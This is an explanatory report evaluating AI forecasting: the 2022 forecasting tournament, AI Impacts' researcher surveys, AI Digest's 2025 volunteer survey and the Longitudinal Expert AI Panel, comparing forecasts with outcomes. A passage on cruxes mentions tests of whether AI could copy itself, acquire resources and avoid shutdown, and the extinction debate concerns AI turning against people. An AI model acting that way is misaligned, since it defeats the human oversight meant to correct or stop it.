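The rules did well partly because the events in many questions were unlikely and many of the quantities moved slowly. Participants' judgement went wrong on green technology, for example, because they expected far too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

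Even a trend rule requires one decision, about the shape of the trend. Suppose a cost has fallen from $10 to $8 in two years. Two years from now, it will be $6 if it keeps falling by the same dollar amount and $6.40 if it keeps falling by the same percentage. Eight years from now, it will be zero in the first case and about $3.30 in the second. The choice therefore affects a forecast for 2040 much more than a forecast for next year.

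An organiser forecasting a tracked measure of AI progress can start with the trend and ask forecasters for reasons to depart from it.

### How strongly the AI results favour the experts

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The Institute reports the probability each group had assigned to four outcomes that occurred. Three are scores on the tests MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

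| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The last column measures how strongly each result favours the experts. The MATH score, for example, was 2.3 times as likely on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters'. If the four results are independent, the ratios multiply:

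2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who initially thought the two groups were equally good guides to AI progress should then favour the experts by about 65 to 1 (64.7 to 1 using the unrounded ratios).

But the results are not independent, because better language models raise scores on all of these tests. Suppose both groups thought only two futures were possible, a fast one in which all four results happen and a slow one in which none do. Each group would then give all four results together the same probability as any one of them. Once the first result was known, the other three would add no further evidence, so all four together would favour the experts only two- to fourfold.

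The right figure is somewhere in between. If the three test scores count as one surprise and the Olympiad as another, the ratio is between 8 to 1 and 13 to 1. Any link between the two surprises would lower it. The experts' better performance on AI is therefore evidence, but much weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests.

The green technology results are another reason for caution. In both of the Institute's examples, hydrogen and carbon capture, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did and were less accurate. A planner who always believed specialists' more optimistic forecasts of their own technology would have done better on AI but worse on these two.

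No one can apply the 65 to 1 ratio, or even a more modest one, to the extinction forecasts either, because the four results concern how fast AI improves. The forecasts of 3% and 0.38% also depend on forecasters' views about whether powerful AI would turn against people and whether people could stop it. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction risk, but only to about 1%.

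### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' accuracy therefore gave planners little reason to favor either low or high estimates of extinction risk.

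The scores therefore don't support the claim that the better forecasters in this tournament were either more or less worried about extinction. It doesn't follow that the high and low estimates are equally plausible, or that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions.

The tournament's 38 questions measure forecasting skill poorly. In the Good Judgment Project, ordinary poll forecasters' rankings in consecutive seasons had a correlation of only 0.38, even though those seasons averaged about 120 questions each. Even if the tournament's scores were that reliable, noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.2 between accuracy and beliefs about risk to about 0.12 (0.2 × √0.38). Among 169 people, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.08 in either direction, so a modest link would be hard to distinguish from none.

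The score also combined questions on different subjects, so someone who was right about hydrogen and wrong about AI could get the same score as someone who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen. A larger set of AI questions might show a pattern that is not visible in the combined score, although forecasters who are good at predicting AI test scores may have no special insight into extinction.

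More questions resolve in 2030, but some can provide strong evidence in only one direction. Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about superintelligent machines, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

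### Twenty-two people look for the source of the disagreement

With 59 questions to discuss, tournament participants had little time to examine any one disagreement in depth. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people eight weeks to work only on AI, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven were experts who were concerned about AI, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

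Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4's release. The Institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the final gap is much wider than the one between typical experts and typical superforecasters.

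Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including AI halving the human population or making life miserable for most people.

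The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

These differences rested on broader assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both groups appealed to past cases, but to different ones, and forecasters cannot use a scoring rule to determine which past cases AI belongs with.

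The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, the Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

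The effect is small partly because the sceptics gave a positive finding only about a 1% chance. They said that such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, so a negative finding should lower the sceptics' estimate only to about 0.09%. Even a positive finding would leave them far below the concerned group.

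The Institute gives the example of a concerned person whose estimate starts at 25% and who finds a question with a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. At least half of the people in each group found a question about this informative or better, but some questions mattered more to one group than the other. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about AI safety research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so evidence that changed one group's estimates would often leave the other's unchanged.

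Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI's abilities were weak cruxes. Forecasters can be scored soonest on these subjects, but better scores would probably do little to settle the argument about extinction. One of the more informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Institute thinks this is most likely because people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence.

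## Two open surveys: AI researchers on distant milestones, and volunteers on the year ahead

The specialists in the 2022 tournament had agreed to spend months debating human extinction, and about half dropped out. A 15-minute survey can reach researchers who would never sign up for that. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round of the longest-running survey of this kind, in which people who publish at leading AI conferences estimate when AI will reach milestones that may be decades away. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 volunteers to forecast the year ahead. Neither organiser selected people for accuracy or paid them for being accurate.

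### Who answers the researchers' survey

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the survey four times. Grace's team writes to every author it can trace, describes the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and offers about $50 for taking part. The first two rounds covered authors from two machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added four more publication venues and wrote to about 20,000 people.

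| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The response rates come from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave the 2022 survey's date as 2059. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart later reported that the 2023 date was 13 years earlier than the previous survey's, which implies a date of 2060 for the 2022 survey.

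The survey's 15% response rate was higher than the 10% or so typical of surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and higher than the 4% a similar survey of AI researchers got. It matters more whether the people who reply think differently from those who don't, and AI Impacts found some differences. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to reply and expected human-level AI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

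In every round, the median researcher has put at least a 5% chance on an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that the figure reflects the profession's views. The tournament could not provide such evidence because so many of its experts had ties to effective altruism.

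But this is not evidence that 5% is correct. If people who can barely remember considering the question give nearly the same answer as people with a particular interest in it, studying the question may have little effect on the answer. The respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. Grace doesn't claim that 5% is correct, and recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. Grace thinks the survey is useful partly because it disproves the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

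### How unstable the dates are

The expected date of human-level AI moved by only a year or two between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two. A large revision is reasonable after a large surprise, but the respondents publish machine learning research, and many of them must have known about language models well before the public did. The jump suggests that their distant forecasts depended heavily on the latest products. Inviting a wider group of researchers in 2023 may also have contributed, although AI Impacts found that this made little difference to answers about extinction.

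The wording of the question matters even more than the year it is asked. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) randomly assigns respondents one of two definitions of human-level AI. Some estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimate when machines will be able to do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. But the date for tasks was 2047 and the date for occupations was 2116.

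*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. However, AI Impacts told both groups to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Some respondents may have overlooked this instruction. Others may find it easier to imagine a machine doing any task they can think of than one replacing every surgeon and teacher.

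The date for occupations was even less stable than the date for tasks. It moved 48 years earlier in one round, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116, and the gap between the two definitions shrank from about a century to 69 years. A government using the "tasks" date would prepare its current working population, but it could leave the problem to future generations if it used the "occupations" date.

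AI Impacts also varies how it asks for probabilities. It asks some respondents how likely human-level AI is within a given number of years, and others how many years it will take for human-level AI to reach a given probability. The two groups' answers don't match, although a person with a settled view would answer both versions consistently. AI Impacts therefore keeps both versions and combines the results.

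To combine the answers, analysts turn each person's into a curve that gives a probability for every future year, then take the mean or median of the curves. Suppose three researchers give human-level AI a 10%, 20% and 90% chance of arriving by 2047. The mean is 40%, but the median is 20%, so the two methods could give very different years for when the combined forecast reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that switching from means to medians has a large effect on the results. It reports very low confidence that medians are better, and more confidence in two other changes: showing the full range of answers instead of one date, and merging the answers about tasks with those about occupations.

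### A Millennium problem 28 years early

Nobody can yet score the survey's forecasts for human-level AI, but one of its other milestones has arrived. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054. One example was any of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the one on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found by the company's AI, of another, the Riemann hypothesis. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of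 a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late, but a forecaster whose median is 2054 hasn't ruled out 2026. We can estimate how surprised that forecaster should be by assuming that the chance of a solution is the same every year.

1. A median 30 years away means that the chance of still having no solution halves every 30 years.
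2. The first solution came about 1.75 years after the survey. The chance of no solution by then was (1/2)^(1.75/30), or about 96%.
3. The forecaster therefore gave about a 4% chance to a solution arriving that soon.
4. For someone whose median was five years away, the same calculation gives 1 − (1/2)^(1.75/5), or about 22%.

The result favours the second forecaster by a little over five to one. The true ratio is probably higher, because someone who expects a long wait usually considers the first few years the least likely. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds less evidence than it seems to, because AI was improving at mathematics generally. Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

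One successful milestone is also weak evidence about the rest of the list. As with contracts on public platforms, the only distant forecasts anyone can score so far are those for events that happened early, so nearly all of these forecasts will look too slow.

### What the volunteers expected of 2025

AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Of the 421 respondents, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. A few were well-known forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third.

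These volunteers expected much more of AI than conference authors did. AI Digest defined human-level AI as the "tasks" question did, and half of the volunteers expected it by 2030. Three-quarters put the chance of it leading to an outcome as bad as extinction above 10%. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the wording.

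The volunteers forecast scores on five tests, plus two measures of AI's place in the economy and in public opinion. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems, scored so that 0 is the starting code and 1 is a strong human solution. The other tests cover software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), hacking competitions (Cybench), everyday computer use (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath). The last column shows the actual change divided by the change the median volunteer expected, so 1 is a perfect forecast and 2 means the change was twice as large as expected.

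| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Actual change ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
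| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

Epoch AI concludes that the volunteers were mostly right about test scores and less accurate about AI's effects in the world. That is broadly true, but two of the test scores rose much faster than the volunteers expected, and their near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck.

OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering the survey, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median answer before the announcement was around 30% below the final score, and the median answer afterwards was around 10% above it. These errors happened to cancel out when AI Digest pooled the answers. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, whereas the final score came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%.

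The other outcomes are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems, and some of the strongest models of late 2025 were never tested on it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. After publishing its analysis, Epoch AI raised the final OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which increased the volunteers' error from about six percentage points to nearly 13.

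The volunteers' forecasts were most clearly wrong on Cybench, where they were too low. Some volunteers judged that the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about good results, because a high score on a hacking test might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts were too high. Volunteers reasoned that companies would work hard to raise their scores on such a prominent test, and that scores already above 70% would soon approach the maximum. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were sound and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped at 81%.

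### Revenue and public concern

The median volunteer expected the three companies' combined revenue to more than triple, but the actual revenue was nearly twice the forecast. This was partly because the starting figure that AI Digest supplied, $4.7 billion, included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. By the end of that year, the true total was about $6.4 billion.

Epoch AI considers the outdated figure a minor part of the explanation, but it may account for about half of the error. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion, 36% more than the volunteers forecast. The actual revenue was another 40% above that. This calculation assumes that people multiplied the number in front of them by a growth rate. Cotra did this, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence, and arrived at about $17 billion.

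Volunteers who gave a range for revenue were also too sure of it. AI Digest invited them to state intervals that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five tests, an average of 81% of the intervals did so, which is almost ideal. On revenue, only 58% did. (Only about a third of respondents gave valid intervals, and the OSWorld figure may predate the corrected score.)

On public concern, the volunteers would have done better to predict no change. They expected the share of Americans who named computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise more than fourfold, and it rose by less than half. Some expected job losses and safety fears to alarm the public, while many others seem to have picked a small round number without much thought. The question is also a poor measure of concern, because someone who is very worried about AI may still name inflation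 or immigration as the main problem.

Epoch AI attributes the weaker forecasts partly to a lack of good data to extrapolate. That fits revenue, since the companies were private and their figures became public late and in pieces. But Gallup publishes a monthly series on public concern, so a lack of data doesn't explain the weak forecast there. FrontierMath also fits the explanation poorly, because the volunteers forecast it better than Cybench even though it was less than two months old and its top score had just risen twelvefold.

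A second explanation is that test scores have a maximum. Once a score has reached 72%, the largest possible underestimate is 28 points, but a company's revenue can keep doubling. Comparisons of accuracy between test scores and revenue should allow for this difference, and the last column of the table only partly corrects for it.

### Changes in OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from its models in four areas. The company's safety framework at the time rated risk as low, medium, high or critical.

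| Area | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |

The Brier score for the three resolved questions is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3, or about 0.26. Someone who answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three related questions can't show that the volunteers lacked skill, but these results give no evidence of skill either.

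Most of the error came from the question on weapons. OpenAI's definition of "high" could be met in two ways: a model could help an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or it could give someone with basic training enough help to create a known one. Many volunteers argued that truly new threats were beyond the models, and Epoch AI agrees with them. They paid too little attention to the second condition, which GPT-5.2 seems to have met. (Superforecasters and biologists made a similar mistake in a separate study.)

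These questions were also partly about OpenAI's behaviour, because the company rates its own models and can rewrite the framework, as it did in April 2025 when it dropped persuasion. A forecaster who knew exactly what the models could do might still have got the answers wrong.

### Short and long timelines

The volunteers who expected human-level AI by 2030 made bolder forecasts for tests such as FrontierMath than those who expected it later. If one group understood AI better, its forecasts for the five tests should have scored higher. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those with later dates averaged +0.059, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, with higher scores being better. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

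People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Epoch AI traces much of their disagreement to whether success on tests is a good sign of progress towards AGI. RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy problems with quick feedback. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so a model can exceed the human standard on RE-Bench without being able to replace researchers.

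So a planner can't use these scores to decide whose AGI date to trust. The same was true in the 2022 tournament, where accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about extinction. The volunteers' result is a little more informative because all the questions were about AI, but it covers only one year.

### First signs from 2026

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are an early check on whether a good respondent learned from the errors of 2025, when Cotra was too optimistic about four of the five tests and far too pessimistic about revenue. For December 2026, Cotra forecast annualised revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Cotra also expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath, excluding its hardest tier.

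The final figures aren't in, but both forecasts look too low. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, and the best FrontierMath score was 94% by September. Cotra's wide range for revenue probably still includes the final figure. But forecasts on tests seem to have gone from too high to too low within a year, so lowering Cotra's test forecasts to correct for the optimism of 2025 would have made this one worse.

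### Why the two surveys did so differently

In December 2024, both groups were forecasting AI's progress in difficult mathematics. The volunteers' median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, while the researchers' median forecast put the solution of a Millennium problem 28 years away. Four differences could explain this contrast.

The most obvious is the time horizon. Small errors in a growth rate compound. If revenue multiplies each year by 1.4 times the factor a forecaster expects, the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.4 after one year and about 5.4 after five. The volunteers forecast only a year ahead, so compounding didn't ruin their answers, but their revenue forecast suggests that it would have over a longer period.

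The type of question also seems to affect accuracy, apart from how far ahead people are predicting. Volunteers could look up the latest FrontierMath score and judge how far it might rise, but researchers had no comparable measure of how close AI was to solving a Millennium problem, because partial progress doesn't produce a proof. The risk ratings were also yes-or-no milestones, and volunteers did no better on them than someone who answered 50%, even though they were predicting only a year ahead. Three ratings from one company are thin evidence, though.

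Who took the survey probably mattered little for the forecasts of test scores, since volunteers with very different views of the future did about equally well. It could have mattered a lot for the mathematics milestone. Half of the volunteers thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better than people, which includes proving theorems, so they would presumably have given a much earlier date than 2054. That date would have been closer to the truth, but it wouldn't prove that they were better forecasters in general, because people who expect every milestone to come early will be right about the ones that do.

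Luck played some part in both surveys' results. The five test scores all depended on the same few companies' models in the same year, so they are much weaker evidence than five independent successes. The researchers' worst miss concerns a single milestone, which Todd picked out because the error was so large.

To separate these explanations with little extra work, AI Impacts could add a few of AI Digest's year-ahead questions to its next survey, and AI Digest could ask its volunteers for dates on the researchers' milestones. If the researchers forecast test scores as well as the volunteers did, the horizon and the type of question would be the likelier causes of the 28-year miss. If the researchers did much worse, planners would have reason to discount their distant dates as well.

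## A standing panel of experts and superforecasters, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Institute questions the same people repeatedly, whereas each round of AI Impacts' survey reaches a somewhat different group. It plans to send members five or six questions about AI roughly every month for three years. Some questions resolve within months and others in 2040 or later. The Institute hopes to learn whether members who are right about next year's AI differ from the others in their views of the distant future.

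### Members, pay and effort

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, give these figures for the first three surveys, which the Institute calls waves.

| Group | People | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | $167 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | $83 | 90 minutes |
| American public | 1,400 | $8 | 29 minutes |

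The Institute pays superforecasters half as much as experts, and they spend twice as long forecasting. It also gives prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations, which neither AI Impacts nor AI Digest did.

Of the experts, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The Institute wanted people whom a government might really consult, so it looked for highly cited researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers and staff of leading AI companies. Most of them did not join. Its lists held about 4,000 names, and only about 280 of those people, or 7%, had completed a survey by the third wave. (Other members came in through colleagues' recommendations.)

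People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who responded, twice their share of the original list. Results barely changed when Murphy and colleagues gave them less weight. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the list but only 8% of the responses. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the lab staff who responded, but that can't supply what the missing employees knew, and lab staff are the people most likely to know how next year's models will perform.

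For a quantity such as a test score, panellists give a median and a range, which they think the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below and the same chance of landing above. Murphy and colleagues used these answers to split the variance of the experts' forecasts, attributing 49% to each person's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between people. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so a typical expert's own uncertainty was only about 70% as wide (√0.49) as the spread of the whole panel's views. A planner who consults a single expert will therefore get too narrow a range, even if that expert is open about their uncertainty.

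### What repeated questions reveal

Suppose half of a 100-person panel puts the chance of an event at 20% and half at 40%, for an average of 30%. If 20 people from the lower group leave, the average rises to 32.5%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Anyone comparing two ordinary surveys could mistake this for a shift in opinion. With a standing panel, the Institute can limit the comparison to people who answered both surveys. This check is necessary for LEAP because 23% fewer experts completed the second wave than the first.

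Surveying the same people repeatedly also shows how steady their answers are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that this may help separate real revisions from noise and find the experts who revise well.

A long series of questions should also measure skill better. The Institute ran nine waves in the first year. At that pace, three years will yield about 150 questions on AI, while the 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions on mixed subjects by mid-2025. If events are about as likely as not, 150 independent yes-or-no questions are enough to tell apart two forecasters whose probabilities differ by about 16 percentage points. LEAP will be less precise than that for some years, because many of its questions resolve in 2030 or later and the release of one strong model can settle several at once.

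### Forecasts that have already failed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes from wave 4, in November and December 2025, that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. In October 2026, Todd compared more of the forecasts with events. Todd has sat on the panel since August 2025, so the comparison is partly a review of Todd's own record. Todd also chose which questions to include.

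The table combines Todd's figures with the Institute's. LiveCodeBench Pro is a difficult programming test, and the forecasts are for its hardest section.

| Measure | Median forecast | Latest figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% (September 2026) | Beaten |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% (about the end of 2025) | Beaten |
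| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2030 | Experts 33% | At least 33% (about the end of 2025) | Matched or beaten |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours (May 2026) | Public's beaten, the others close |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion (July 2026) | Beaten |
| Share of American work hours that AI assists, 2030 | Experts 18%, public 10% | 5.7% (end of 2025) | Open |

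The panel's clearest miss was on FrontierMath. The best score was 19% when the panel answered in mid-2025, and the median expert expected it to rise by about ten points a year. It rose by about 21 points in the next six months and passed the experts' forecast for 2030 more than four years early.

The median expert's programming forecast for 2030 failed even faster, within weeks on either of two reported scores, but the test is small. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hardest section of the set it attempted, which means it solved five of 15 problems. A reader commenting on the Institute's post noted that earlier models had already solved three between them. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15.

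METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 18 minutes higher. Todd had forecast six hours for the same date and still thought in October that this was on track. If he is right, all three groups' forecasts were far too low.

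### Work and mathematics

The forecasts about work are harder to judge. According to Todd, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. But the Institute had told panellists that the starting share was 2%, a figure from an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft put the November 2024 share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who forecast 4% were therefore predicting that the share would double, but if it started at 4.1%, it grew by only about 39%. They underestimated the share but may have overestimated its growth. An outdated starting figure similarly distorted the revenue forecasts in AI Digest's survey.

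The share would have to grow by about 26% a year to reach the experts' median forecast of 18% by the end of 2030.

In August and September 2025, experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that superforecasters and the public largely agreed. OpenAI published its solution to the problem on fluid flow a year after the survey.

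The panel's written explanations help show what it got wrong. Many optimists cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, which turned out to be the one on fluid flow. They had the right problem but not the right company. Many doubters cited the base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others pointed out that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Their low probabilities partly reflected the wait for a prize, so they are weaker evidence of what these panelists thought AI could do.

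### How much the misses prove

As with the researchers' milestones, forecasts that have failed before their deadline can only have been too low, so the size of the misses is better evidence of a bias than their direction. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for FrontierMath at the end of 2030, and models reached 90% in 2026.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. LEAP supports this for the public, whose median forecasts for FrontierMath, METR's time horizon and AI-assisted work were all below the experts'. Its support is weaker for superforecasters. In the first three waves they expected slightly less progress than experts overall, but they gave similar answers on the Millennium problems, and their forecast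 for METR's time horizon was slightly higher and therefore better. These results give little reason to prefer one of these two groups over the other, and both groups' forecasts about mathematics would have misled a planner.

Todd's forecasts were also too low, and Todd gives two reasons. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged the shape of the trend by thinking in percentage points, when on a hard test a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

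The first explanation is a reasonable bet that went wrong, and forecasters who make such bets will sometimes be wrong in the other direction. The second is a mistake that a panellist can correct, and Todd reports correcting it by the end of 2025.

### A question that panellists may have misread

One of the most widely quoted results from the first wave was about how fast AI would progress by 2030. The Institute described three scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a widely useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

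Instead of asking for that chance, the Institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose, at the end of 2030, each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that a careful person could give very different answers to the two questions. The following example uses rounder numbers than titotal's.

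1. A panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance.
2. If progress is rapid, the panellist expects 85% of members to choose "rapid". If it isn't, 20% will choose it anyway, because people will disagree about what happened.
3. The expected share is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%.

The Institute scores these answers by squared error, so 35% is the panellist's best answer. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. It is also awkward to infer a panellist's own belief from their answer. A panellist who answered 23%, with the same expectations about other members, would believe that rapid progress had only about a 5% chance.

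Many panellists probably didn't do any of this. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. If everyone simply gave their own probability, the original report was right by accident, but nobody can tell from the answers how many did.

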